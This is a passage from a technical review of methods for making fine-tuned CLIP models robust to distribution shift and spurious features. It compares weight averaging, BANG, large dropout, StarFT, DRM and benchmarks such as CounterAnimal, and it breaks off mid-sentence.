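Models can share core features without harm, and averaging their weights then improves robustness by giving those features more influence. But if they share all their spurious features, averaging their outputs has no benefit, and averaging their weights is worse than using one model.

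Weight averaging should therefore do better if two models share a larger proportion of their core features than of their spurious ones. Lin and colleagues conjecture that this is usually so, because images contain few core features and many spurious ones. In their experiments with CLIP, averaging weights beat averaging outputs on the shifted ImageNet sets. It had no advantage in classifying scenes, cars, textures and food, where a model fine-tuned on ImageNet would have learned few of the relevant core features. These results fit this explanation, but nobody has measured which features the two models share.

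Weight averaging does not always help. In tests that included coloured digits, *Improving OOD Generalization of Pre-trained Encoders via Aligned Embedding-Space Ensembles* (2024) found that encoders with averaged weights did about as well as single encoders. Aligning the encoders' embeddings and then combining them worked better.

### Thirty-two coloured patches

We don't have a complete list of the spurious features in real images, so Lin and colleagues built a dataset in which they controlled all of them. Each image shows a handwritten digit and 32 coloured patches. In training, the colour of every patch corresponds perfectly to the digit, and each patch uses a different colour code. In testing, each patch takes a random colour with probability p. They trained small networks from different random starting weights and averaged their outputs. A second dataset used the same colour code for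 all 32 patches, so it had only one spurious feature. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| p | 32 features, single networks | 32 features, two averaged | One feature, single networks | One feature, two averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.1 and 71.8 | 78.6 | 37.4 and 37.6 | 37.4 |
| 0.80 | 48.6 and 49.3 | 55.3 | 27.9 and 28.1 | 27.9 |
| 0.90 | 26.0 and 26.6 | 29.3 | 19.3 and 19.5 | 19.3 |

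Averaging networks helps when there are many spurious features, and averaging more networks helps further. At p = 0.80 with 32 features, accuracy rises from 49.3% for one network to 64.9% for sixteen, but with only one feature, even sixteen networks bring no gain. Lin and colleagues tested what the networks relied on by blacking out one patch at a time. Different networks depended on different patches, and the average depended on more of them.

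With a single spurious feature, the networks seem to rely almost entirely on that feature. At p = 0.70 the colour indicates the correct class 37% of the time (30% because the link holds, plus 7% by luck), which is almost exactly the networks' accuracy. This reliance is the simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues described, and averaging cannot correct it because every network has the same bias. The result may also help explain why WiSE-FT with ViT-L/14 did no better than a linear probe in Zhu and colleagues' comparison on Waterbirds, where the background is the one dominant cue.

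The patches are unusually well suited to showing the benefit of diversity. At p = 0.70, an average of about 12 of the 32 patches still indicate the right digit, and only about two indicate each wrong one. A classifier that ignored the digit and gave every patch an equal vote would nearly always be right. The experiment shows that the errors of spurious features can cancel out when the features fail independently and remain informative, but not how often real features meet those conditions. It also tests only averaged outputs, because Lin and colleagues had no suitable pretrained model whose fine-tuned versions they could average.

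*Model soups need only one ingredient* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026) introduces MonoSoup, a method that keeps much of the benefit of averaging many fine-tuned CLIP models while using only one. MonoSoup splits the change that fine-tuning made to each layer into strong and weak directions and gives each part a new weight. Lin and colleagues' emphasis on diversity would suggest that several models are needed, but this result is less of a problem for their account than it seems, since a pretrained model plus a reweighted change is still a kind of mixture of the old model and the new.

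### When one model is too confident

Averaging can cancel errors only if neither model's scores are much larger than the other's. In the dog example, suppose the model that uses fur becomes three times as confident, giving scores of (1.2, 0, 1.8). The average is now (0.8, 0.3, 0.9), so the answer is "camel". Any factor above two brings the error back.

Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuned CLIP has this fault. On ImageNet-A, its average confidence is over 70% but its accuracy is 37%, while zero-shot CLIP's confidence roughly matches its accuracy. Their method, BANG (balanced averaging), makes the fine-tuned model less confident before averaging it with the original. It uses the standard techniques of label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the right class to the others, and Mixup, which trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. The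 results are for ViT-B/16, in per cent.

| Model | ImageNet | Five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.3 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuning with Mixup and label smoothing | 82.9 | 56.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| BANG with label smoothing only | 82.1 | 63.9 |
| BANG with both | 81.6 | 64.9 |

BANG is 1.9 points more accurate than WiSE-FT under distribution shift and almost as accurate on ImageNet. About three fifths of the gain comes from ImageNet-A, where accuracy rises from 52.2% to 58.2%. BANG also corrects more of the errors that fine-tuning introduced. With BANG, 13.4% of images in the shifted sets are ones that zero-shot CLIP gets right, the fine-tuned model gets wrong and the averaged model gets right, compared with 10.6% with WiSE-FT.

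Part of this improvement could come from a better fine-tuned model, since Mixup and label smoothing raise that model's own accuracy on the shifted test sets by 2.8 points. To separate the two effects, Lin and colleagues scaled down the weights of the plainly fine-tuned model before averaging, and reached 64.1%. But their formula is the same as WiSE-FT's with a smaller share for the fine-tuned model, and they picked the best share separately for each shifted test set. The experiment shows that an even mix contains too much of the fine-tuned model, but overconfidence need not be the reason. Comparing types of data augmentation gives better evidence. Models fine-tuned on flipped, rotated or recoloured images were no less overconfident, and they scored only 63.1% to 63.4% after averaging.

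Some fine-tuning methods may already provide much of the benefit of averaging. Kim and colleagues found that mixing in zero-shot weights did not raise the reference accuracy of CaRot or StarFT, perhaps because both methods train the model to match another model's outputs.

### Fine-tuning with very large dropout

Instead of averaging several models, one can train a single model to spread its reliance over many features. Zhang and Bottou (2024), in *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout*, do this with dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen features at each training step. Ordinary training tends to drop a feature that adds nothing to those the network already uses, even if it would be useful under a different distribution. Zhang and Bottou make such features useful during training by removing most of the others. If Φ(x) is the vector of features that enters the last layer, they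 replace it with

$$\Phi_{\text{dropout}}(x)=\frac{m}{1-\lambda}\odot\Phi(x)$$

The vector m contains random zeros and ones, ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and λ is the fraction of features switched off. Zhang and Bottou use λ = 0.9, so about a tenth of the features remain at each step, and these are multiplied by ten. A classifier that relied on one feature would have to guess in 90% of the steps. With ten features that each predict the label, at least one remains active in 65% of the steps, and with fifty, in 99.5%.

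They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet on four image collections, each divided into four domains, such as photographs and sketches. They trained each network on three domains and tested it on the fourth. The table gives average accuracy on the unseen domain, in per cent.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 72.0 | 70.5 |
| Averaging weights from one training run | 72.9 | 70.6 |
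| Averaging weights from several runs | 72.3 | 70.4 |
| 90% dropout | 74.0 | 71.4 |

Dropout beats both kinds of weight averaging, and averaging the outputs of several dropout models brings the ResNet-50 only to 74.6%. The dropout rate need not be extreme, since 50% already gives 73.3%. Averaging the weights of models from separate runs helped less than averaging those of successive versions from a single run. This fits the diversity account poorly, because models from separate runs should differ more, but the differences in results are small.

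Dropout at this rate works only if the network already has many features. When Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-50 from random weights, rates above 50% lowered accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar domains. Dropout added 0.6 points for a network with simple ImageNet pretraining and 2.0 points for one whose pretraining used many more kinds of image alteration. They expect larger benefits for models with broader pretraining, which would include CLIP, but have not tested this. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a related result in a language model with 135 million parameters, where dropout during training after pretraining helped the model keep its earlier abilities when it was fine-tuned again.

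Zhang and Bottou did not separate core from spurious features, so their results support redundancy in general more than Lin and colleagues' claim about spurious features. A network forced to use more features may pick up the dog's ears and tail as well as the snow and the fence, and the extra core features alone could explain the gain. Measuring worst-group accuracy would help distinguish these explanations, especially on data with one dominant shortcut, where spurious features are unlikely to cancel out.

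## Whether the original model is a good guide

StarFT and DRM are designed to suppress spurious features, but both also train the fine-tuned model to imitate zero-shot CLIP, as CAR-FT and CaRot do. If imitation accounts for most of their success, they are weak evidence that suppressing spurious features makes models more robust. Imitation also makes a method depend on zero-shot CLIP, which performs poorly on some tasks and relies on some spurious features itself.

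### StarFT without the spurious words

StarFT's penalty keeps the fine-tuned model's outputs close to CLIP's on captions with an added background. To find out how much the added words matter, Kim and colleagues started from FLYP, which has no teacher, and introduced the parts of the penalty one at a time. The table gives their results, in per cent, for ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| Captions in the penalty | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Four shifted sets |
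|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (FLYP) | 82.6 | 71.4 | 60.6 |
| Plain class captions | 80.4 | 77.3 | 63.2 |
| With random words added | 82.3 | 77.6 | 63.8 |
| With spurious words added | 82.7 | 78.0 | 64.2 |
| Full StarFT (adds masking and a declining weight) | 82.9 | 77.7 | 64.4 |

Matching CLIP's outputs on plain captions raises average accuracy under distribution shift by 2.6 points. Adding random words to the captions raises it by another 0.6, and using spurious words instead of random ones adds a further 0.4. So only about a ninth of the 3.6-point gain depends on what the added words mean. On ImageNet-R, where StarFT has its largest lead over FLYP, matching on plain captions alone raises accuracy by 5.9 points. That explains how a penalty aimed at backgrounds can help so much with paintings and cartoons.

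The extra words mainly restore reference accuracy, which plain captions lower by 2.2 points. With plain captions, the penalty and the training loss apply to the same text, so the penalty pulls the model back towards CLIP's original outputs while the loss pulls it towards the labels. Adding any words, even random ones, means the two apply to different captions. Lipsum-FT, which matches CLIP's outputs on meaningless strings, probably benefits from the same separation.

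A weaker penalty might have restored reference accuracy too, but Kim and colleagues report no run that combines plain captions with masking or a declining weight. In full StarFT, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1.0 increases average shifted accuracy from 63.1% to 64.9% but lowers ImageNet accuracy from 83.0% to 82.4%.

The choice of which spurious feature to describe also makes little difference. Background descriptions give a shifted average of 64.4%, texture and image resolution descriptions each give 64.7%, and all three together give 64.8%. If StarFT worked mainly by blocking a background shortcut, phrases like "with a fuzzy texture" should have worked much worse than background descriptions.

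The words about backgrounds may matter more on Waterbirds than they do on ImageNet. StarFT reached 40.2% on the worst group in Waterbirds, while CAR-FT and CaRot, which also imitate CLIP, reached 24.8% and 27.1%, so imitating CLIP doesn't seem to produce this gain by itself. Running the plain-caption and random-word versions on Waterbirds would be an easy check, but the ablation covers only ImageNet and its variants.

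### What DRM gains from its teacher

DRM learns from ordinary labels through class names and from CLIP's soft labels through descriptions of core features, then mixes the two classifiers at test time. Li and colleagues varied these parts on iWildCam with the larger ViT-L/14 and reported macro F1 scores.

| Second training signal | Learned through | Captions at test time | Reference | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
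| None (FLYP) | – | Class names | 56.0 | 41.9 |
| CLIP's soft labels | Class names | Class names | 54.4 | 45.1 |
| CLIP's soft labels | Descriptions | Class names | 60.4 | 45.1 |
| CLIP's soft labels (full DRM) | Descriptions | Both | 61.8 | 49.2 |
| Ordinary labels | Descriptions | Both | 57.3 | 45.1 |
| CLIP's unadjusted outputs | Descriptions | Both | 32.1 | 24.2 |

Isolating the effect of the descriptions in training requires comparing models that use the same captions at test time. With class names at test time, learning the soft labels through descriptions raises the reference score from 54.4 to 60.4 and leaves the shifted score at 45.1. The pattern resembles StarFT's, in that imitating CLIP raises the shifted score but somewhat lowers the reference score, and separate captions then raise the reference score by more than it fell. DRM's shifted score rises further, to 49.2, because it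 mixes two classifiers at test time.

Li and colleagues suggest that the descriptions help on the reference test because they preserve core features, so the model draws on more varied features and overfits less. A conflict between the two signals is a simpler explanation, and another of their runs supports it. When they used descriptions for both signals, the reference score was still only 54.0, so having two sets of captions seems to matter more than having descriptions.

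In the fifth row of the table, DRM uses ordinary labels for both signals, with no teacher, and still scores 45.1 under shift. So of the 7.3 points by which DRM beats FLYP, 3.2 come from the second set of captions and the mixing, and 4.1 depend on CLIP's soft labels. In another variant, CLIP made the soft labels from class names, and the scores fell to 54.4 and 45.1. These two scores are identical to those in the second row, so they may be a copying error. If they are correct, they are good evidence that the content of the descriptions matters.

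Imitating CLIP is not quite the same as preserving it. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 that had been trained only on ImageNet and so had no CLIP features to lose. Soft labels from a CLIP ViT-L/14 still helped, giving a score of 39.1 on iWildCam under distribution shift, compared with 36.4 for LP-FT. A teacher can evidently supply information that the dataset's labels lack, and this may account for part of what looks like preservation in fine-tuned CLIP models.

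### When CLIP hardly knows the task

Zero-shot CLIP is a poor teacher for wildlife camera and satellite images. Kim and colleagues found that CaRot, the strongest preservation method in their ImageNet tests, did badly on both, but Li and colleagues got much better results with CaRot. All results are for ViT-B/16.

| Method and source | iWildCam, reference | iWildCam, shifted | FMoW, reference | FMoW, shifted |
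|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP (both) | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| FLYP (Kim) | 48.5 | 36.6 | 68.6 | 40.1 |
| CaRot (Kim) | 40.6 | 29.2 | 51.9 | 26.8 |
| StarFT (Kim) | 50.1 | 37.1 | 68.4 | 41.0 |
| FLYP (Li) | 52.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 41.3 |
| CaRot (Li) | 49.7 | 34.3 | 68.8 | 39.8 |

In the first comparison, CaRot scores 8 points below FLYP on the iWildCam reference test and 17 points below it on the FMoW one. Kim and colleagues attribute this to CaRot's teacher, which changes during training. That explanation is a little puzzling, because such a teacher should improve during training, while StarFT's teacher stays as weak as it was at the start.

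The settings are a more likely cause. Kim and colleagues took the settings for the moving average from the original CaRot paper, while Li and colleagues chose the settings for all methods using validation data from the training domain. In Li and colleagues' results, CaRot is 2.5 points behind FLYP on iWildCam's reference test and level with it on FMoW's. So a weak teacher doesn't necessarily ruin the model, but it doesn't help either, since CaRot is behind FLYP under shift in both papers.

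Other preservation methods do only slightly better than plain fine-tuning when CLIP is weak. In Li and colleagues' tests, plain fine-tuning scored 35.0 on the shifted iWildCam data, and L2-SP, TPGM and Lipsum-FT scored between 35.3 and 36.6.

StarFT avoids harm partly by relying less on its teacher. Outside ImageNet, Kim and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5. Masking same-class captions also helps. With the mask, StarFT scored 37.1 on iWildCam's shifted test data, only half a point above FLYP's 36.6. Without it, the score fell to 35.0.

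DRM gains more from the same weak model, but only after correcting its outputs. Training on CLIP's raw outputs cut the shifted score to 24.2, far below FLYP's 41.9. After the correction, the soft label of a cougar photo depends on how well it matches the description of a cougar compared with other cougar photos. This is probably easier than telling 182 species apart. CLIP may confuse a cougar with other cats and still give higher similarities to the photos that clearly show a large tawny cat.

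Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrote inaccurate descriptions of eye diseases and breast tissue. They also warn that DRM depends on what CLIP learned in pretraining, from data that OpenAI has not disclosed.

### How much CLIP relies on backgrounds

The original model can also be capable of the task and still rely on spurious features. The usual evidence is CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, which Kim and colleagues put at 25.9%. But this number varies widely between papers. Zhu and colleagues measured 26.5% for ViT-L/14, while Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) report 83.6% for the same architecture in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*

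CLIP relies on the background, but a worst-group accuracy of 25.9% exaggerates how much. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* reports that moving the birds to the wrong background lowers accuracy from 88.3% to 70.1% for waterbirds and from 99.1% to 90.5% for landbirds. In Yang and colleagues' evaluation, the drops were 22 and 9 points. The drops are fairly similar, even though CLIP's accuracy on waterbirds differs by more than 30 points between the two evaluations. The evaluations differ mostly in how biased CLIP is towards "landbird", which the wording of the captions could easily affect, since few people on the web call a sparrow a "landbird".

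The captions can also affect how much a model relies on spurious cues, as Li and colleagues' balance beam example suggested. They made a similar comparison on Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes with strong spurious cues, by removing either the background or the object from each image.

| Caption | Whole image | Background removed | Object removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 0.347 | 0.239 (−31.1%) | 0.341 (−1.9%) |
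| Description of core features | 0.266 | 0.239 (−10.3%) | 0.118 (−55.6%) |

These figures are absolute similarities, but classification depends on how similar an image is to one caption relative to the others, so they don't translate directly into errors. They still suggest that the same weights can be a bad or a fairly good guide to core features, depending on the text. Most preservation methods use class names or generic templates as their text.

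### CounterAnimal

Waterbirds consists of collages, and researchers designed the usual ImageNet variants with the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers in mind. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) wanted to test the shortcuts that CLIP itself learns from the web. For each of many animals, they downloaded 300 to 800 recent photos from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations. They discarded unclear photos by hand and labelled the backgrounds of the rest.

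Wang and colleagues then used a CLIP model (ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-400M) to classify the photos, and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy became the easy group and the one with the lowest became the hard group. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, has 45 classes, 7,174 easy photos and 5,926 hard ones. The same model recognises 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of those in trees.

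The table shows how some CLIP models do, in per cent, when they have to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Model | Pretraining data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (selected the photos) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9 | 63.3 | 17.6 |
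| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |

The model used to select the backgrounds has the largest drop, as expected, because choosing its best and worst backgrounds also picks up chance differences. But every other CLIP model also drops, so the hard photos must be harder for CLIP models generally. Larger models drop less. Training on five times as much LAION data makes little difference, but training on DataComp-1B, a more carefully filtered collection, brings the drop below ten points.

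ImageNet classifiers lose less accuracy on the hard photos than CLIP models that do equally well on the easy ones, so Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is not always more robust. The comparison is unfair to CLIP, though, because the hard photos were selected using its failures. A test built from one model's failures tends to make other kinds of model look better, and ImageNet-A is unfair in the same way to the ResNet-50 used to select its images. Wang and colleagues chose this design to expose CLIP's shortcuts, not to rank models.

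*Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* (2024), the same work under an earlier title, also explains the shortcuts with a theorem that CLIP learns to match backgrounds with the names of objects when the two appear together often enough in the training data. The contrastive loss rewards any feature that helps to find the right caption, such as snow for "polar bear". In the paper's experiments, fine-tuning CLIP on data with artificial spurious features gave no more robustness with the contrastive loss than with ordinary supervised training. This is evidence against the idea that FLYP could avoid shortcuts just by keeping CLIP's original objective.

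If ImageNet models lack some of CLIP's background shortcuts, fine-tuning on ImageNet might weaken those shortcuts, and a method that keeps the model close to CLIP would hinder this. How serious the problem is depends on whether backgrounds cause the accuracy drop on CounterAnimal.

### Background, viewpoint and scale

Photographs of the same animal against different backgrounds differ in other respects too. CounterAnimal's easy flamingo photos show the birds in water, and its hard ones show them against the sky. A flamingo in the sky is usually flying, with its neck stretched out, and the camera is often far below it.

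To test the role of the background, Rubinstein and colleagues used a segmentation model to cut out each object, placed it on plain grey, enlarged it to fill the frame, and gave the result to CLIP's ViT-L/14. The drop on CounterAnimal shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5. It should have vanished if backgrounds caused all of it. They conclude that backgrounds matter but may not be the main reason the hard photos are hard.

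The share that remains is uncertain in both directions. Enlarging the cut-outs also removes differences in the animals' size, so some of the 6.5 points that disappeared may have nothing to do with background. But a less precise segmentation method left a drop of 12.7 points, so better masks might leave less than 8.5. Rubinstein and colleagues used the true label to choose among the cut-outs, which inflates accuracy, but choosing without it gave a similar drop of 8.8 points. They also tried AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the mask as an additional input, and the drop shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. That result is less informative because AlphaCLIP still receives the background as input and may use it.

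Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, left the photos as they were and looked at which part of each one led CLIP to its answer. Their method groups the patches of an image into clusters with similar embeddings, such as "fur" or "water". It then prevents CLIP from attending to one cluster at a time. If s is the similarity between image and caption, and s_k the similarity with cluster k hidden, the importance of that cluster is

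$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$

When CLIP misclassified a photo, Agarwal and colleagues computed these weights for the wrong answer and compared them with an outline of the animal. They counted the error as caused by the background if the important clusters lay mostly outside the outline.

The ViT-B/16 tested misclassified 32.1% of the easy photos and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the proportion of background-driven errors was similar, at 6.2% and 7.3%. If these are proportions of the errors, as the paper's other figures imply, background-driven mistakes affected 2.0% of easy photos and 3.4% of hard ones, and would explain only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-percentage-point difference in error rate. About 60% of the errors on CounterAnimal were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

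This method probably underestimates the effect of the background, which can change CLIP's answer when two classes score similarly, even if it isn't the most important part of the image. Suppose CLIP mistakes a polar bear on grass for a brown bear. The bear's outline and fur contribute most to that answer, so the method would count the error as a confusion between similar animals, even if CLIP would have classified the same bear correctly on snow. Rubinstein and colleagues' test would detect the background's effect because it changes the background and measures the result. This may be why they attribute so much more of the drop to the background.

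Agarwal and colleagues then built COVAR, a dataset that let them vary one factor at a time. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings. CLIP's ViT-B/16 scored 23.8 points lower on average on the edited images than on the original photos. The drop was close to zero for some classes and more than 50 points for others. Part of it may come from flaws in the edited images rather than the new settings.

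Next they altered the edited images further. The table gives results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, in per cent.

| Change to the images | Accuracy | Errors driven by background |
|---|---|---|
| New background only | 52.2 | 15.6 |
| Also flipped left to right | 52.3 | 13.8 |
| Also rotated | 42.6 | 16.0 |
| Also seen from another viewpoint | 26.1 | 16.8 |
| Also at another scale | 25.0 | 33.9 |

Changes in viewpoint and scale each halve accuracy, so if the hard animals in CounterAnimal are more often distant or in unusual poses, that would explain part of the drop. Agarwal and colleagues argue that they are, but did not measure how the easy and hard groups differ in viewpoint or size. A new viewpoint makes the object harder to recognise without increasing the share of background-driven errors, while a change of scale doubles that share. CLIP apparently relies on the background when the object is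 small, so scale and background shortcuts are compatible explanations for errors on distant animals.

Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that carefully filtered pretraining data reduces reliance on backgrounds, which would agree with the DataComp result on CounterAnimal, but their own figures are mixed. For ViT-L/14 on the images with new backgrounds, 15.7% of errors were background-driven with DataComp and 17.1% with OpenAI's data. For ViT-B/32, the share was higher with DataComp, at 23.6% compared with 14.0%.

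### The case for staying close to CLIP

Someone who favours preservation can accept all this, because CLIP can still be a good guide if it has fewer shortcuts than a model learns from a small labelled dataset.

Several comparisons suggest that broader pretraining makes a model rely less on spurious features. *Spurious Features Everywhere* tested classifiers on photographs that show a spurious feature without the class, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird. All models trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes relied heavily on such features. Models first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes, relied on them less, but still considerably. One possible reason is that the larger collection has classes for bird feeders, flagpoles and eucalyptus, so a model has to learn to tell a bird feeder from a hummingbird. CLIP learns from web captions, which name an even wider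 range of things, so it should benefit in the same way.

Training on ImageNet can undo some of the benefit. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorts the images of each class by how strongly the usual spurious cues appear in them, and compares the accuracy of 89 models at the two ends of the ranking. Here, too, effective robustness is how far accuracy without the cues exceeds what one would expect from accuracy with them. This robustness fell considerably when CLIP's encoder stayed fixed and only a new last layer was trained on ImageNet. Since the features had not changed, the drop must have come from how the new layer weighted them.

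Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, reached a similar result by looking inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few out of thousands of components, many of which correspond to something a person can name. The contribution of component j, with activation a_j, to the similarity y between an image and a caption is roughly

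$$R_j \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

They worked out how much every component normally contributes for each ImageNet class. They then looked for images of other things that CLIP confidently assigned to the class because some component contributed far more than usual, and inspected those images by hand. They found more than 220 failures, caused by ambiguous words (such as "crane"), compound names (such as "Egyptian cat"), writing in the picture, or spurious visual cues.

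They then tested how well different classifiers could tell real members of a class from these misleading images. Classifying by captions resisted spurious visual cues better than a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features. It did worse on images containing text and on ambiguous words such as "crane", which a trained classifier doesn't have to interpret. The choice of cues may favour captions somewhat, the reverse of the selection problem in CounterAnimal, because 50 of them came from *Spurious Features Everywhere*, which had looked for them in ImageNet classifiers.

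Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma from the image features of a CLIP model for skin lesions. The classifier learned to treat a red tint as a sign that a lesion was harmless. When they made the images redder, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanomas and rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on harmless lesions. They then retrained the classifier while randomly varying the features along the direction that represents redness, and the same tint lowered accuracy on melanomas by only 5 points. The CLIP encoder already represented redness, but the classifier learned the shortcut from the labelled data.

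On CelebA, averaging a trained probe with the zero-shot classifier undid most of the damage from training. But CLIP cannot correct a shortcut that it shares with the fine-tuned model, and there may be many of these. *Spuriosity Rankings* also compares how much worse models do on each class when its spurious cues are missing. The most affected classes tend to be the same across models, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs. Polar bears appear on snow both in ImageNet and in the captioned web images used to train CLIP, so CLIP is likely to be least reliable as a guide on some of the same classes where fine-tuning most needs correcting.

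## Whether the tests can tell the two explanations apart

Most of the evidence for both explanations comes from accuracy on shifted test sets. The domain-shift explanation predicts that accuracy will fall on new kinds of image, such as sketches, while the spurious-feature explanation predicts that it will fall when familiar pairings of object and background change, such as when huskies appear on grass. A test set that changes both the kind of image and the pairings gives little reason to prefer either explanation.

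### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, gave the two kinds of change names and a measure. Diversity shift occurs when the training or test data contain features that the other lacks. Correlation shift occurs when a feature appears in both but goes with different labels. Let p and q be the training and test distributions, y the label and z the non-core features of an image. If S contains the values of z that occur in only one distribution, and T those that occur in both, then

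$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\;\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Both measures run from 0 to 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either distribution.

In a version of Waterbirds with equally many waterbirds and landbirds, water and land each make up half of the backgrounds in both training and testing, so there is no diversity shift. Waterbirds appear in 95% of the images with water backgrounds in training and 50% in testing. Landbirds appear in the same shares of the images with land backgrounds, so the correlation shift is 0.45. If the training images were all photographs and the test images all drawings, diversity shift would be 1.

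Real images aren't labelled with their non-core features, so Ye and colleagues train a network to distinguish training images from test images, and compute both measures from the features it learns. This worked well on coloured digits, where they controlled the shifts. The table combines their estimates for real datasets with an informal description of each test set.

| Test set | New kinds of input | Changed pairings | Estimated diversity shift | Estimated correlation shift |
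|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Hardly any | Slight differences in the choice of photos | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures, cartoons | Objects without their usual setting | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white drawings | Objects without their usual setting | – | – |
| ImageNet-A | Some odd views | Cues that mislead a ResNet-50 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| ObjectNet | Unusual angles | Objects in the wrong room | – | – |
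| DomainNet | Other styles | Settings that vary with style | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| iWildCam | New camera locations | Species in different vegetation and light | – | – |
| FMoW | Later years | Regional differences in buildings | – | – |
| Waterbirds | None | Birds on the wrong background | – | – |
| CelebA | Hardly any | Hair colour and gender | 0.02 | 0.29 |

By these descriptions, most of the sets contain both kinds of shift. Ye and colleagues conclude that one kind dominates in most existing datasets, but they cite the ImageNet variants as mixtures. Their estimates for those variants are hard to believe. ImageNet-R scores 0.06 for diversity shift, while PACS, which also contains paintings and sketches, scores 0.81. ImageNetV2, a careful copy of ImageNet, has almost as much correlation shift as digits with a reversed colour code, which score 0.55. Their diversity shift estimate for one set of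 tissue images, 1.07, exceeds the theoretical maximum.

How a test set was built is probably a better guide. *Spawrious* (2023) classifies benchmarks this way, with FMoW having new domains but no reversal of the correlations in its training data, and Waterbirds and CelebA having spurious correlations but no new domains.

Even a test with only one kind of shift doesn't show why a model fails. Suppose a model has learned from one wildlife camera to associate a certain fallen log with cougars. At a new location the log is missing, which counts as diversity shift, but the model fails because it relied on a shortcut. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) gives a related example, in which a model trained only on people with black hair becomes less certain about people with grey hair. Hair colour could not predict any label in training because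 everyone's hair was black, yet the model had come to depend on it. Conversely, a drop in accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background can come from damaged shape features.

The distinction may still matter for choosing a method. Ye and colleagues compared ordinary training with 15 methods for improving robustness. Three methods did better than ordinary training overall on datasets with mainly diversity shift, and two others did better on datasets with mainly correlation shift, but all five did worse than ordinary training on the other kind of dataset. This evidence is thin, however, because the two methods that did better under correlation shift owed their advantage entirely to results on coloured digits.

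### An average that hides a loss

Suppose a test set has 800 sketches of birds and 200 photographs of birds on the wrong background. The table gives invented numbers of correct answers for a zero-shot model and for the same model fine-tuned in two different ways.

| Model | Sketches (800) | Wrong background (200) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 480 (60%) | 140 (70%) | 620 (62%) |
| Method A | 560 (70%) | 90 (45%) | 650 (65%) |
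| Method B | 500 (62.5%) | 150 (75%) | 650 (65%) |

Method A makes the model much worse at recognising birds in photographs with unusual backgrounds, but average accuracy still rises by three points because the model improves on sketches, which are four times as common. The average would have fallen only if photographs with unusual backgrounds made up more than about 29% of the test set. Methods A and B have the same average, so someone who saw only that figure could not tell that A had learned a shortcut.

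The usual average over five ImageNet variants has the same weakness. It mixes sketches, paintings and photos of objects in unusual positions, in proportions that depend on which datasets happened to be available.

### Why reference and shifted accuracy rise together

Accuracy on shifted data usually rises with reference accuracy, which seems to suggest that harmful shortcuts have little effect. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and found that the two accuracies often follow the kind of straight line used as the baseline for effective robustness. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% on FMoW. On iWildCam it accounted for 88.1% among models pretrained on ImageNet and 53.6% among models trained from random weights. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, changing the settings, stopping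 training early or using less data moved models along the line but rarely off it.

One exception was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% reference accuracy scored between about 50%, which is chance, and 95% at a new hospital.

A simplified model helps to explain both cases. Suppose a classifier goes by the background on a fraction r of photographs and by the animal's shape on the rest. Shape gives the right answer with probability a everywhere. The background gives it with probability b on reference data and b′ on shifted data. Then

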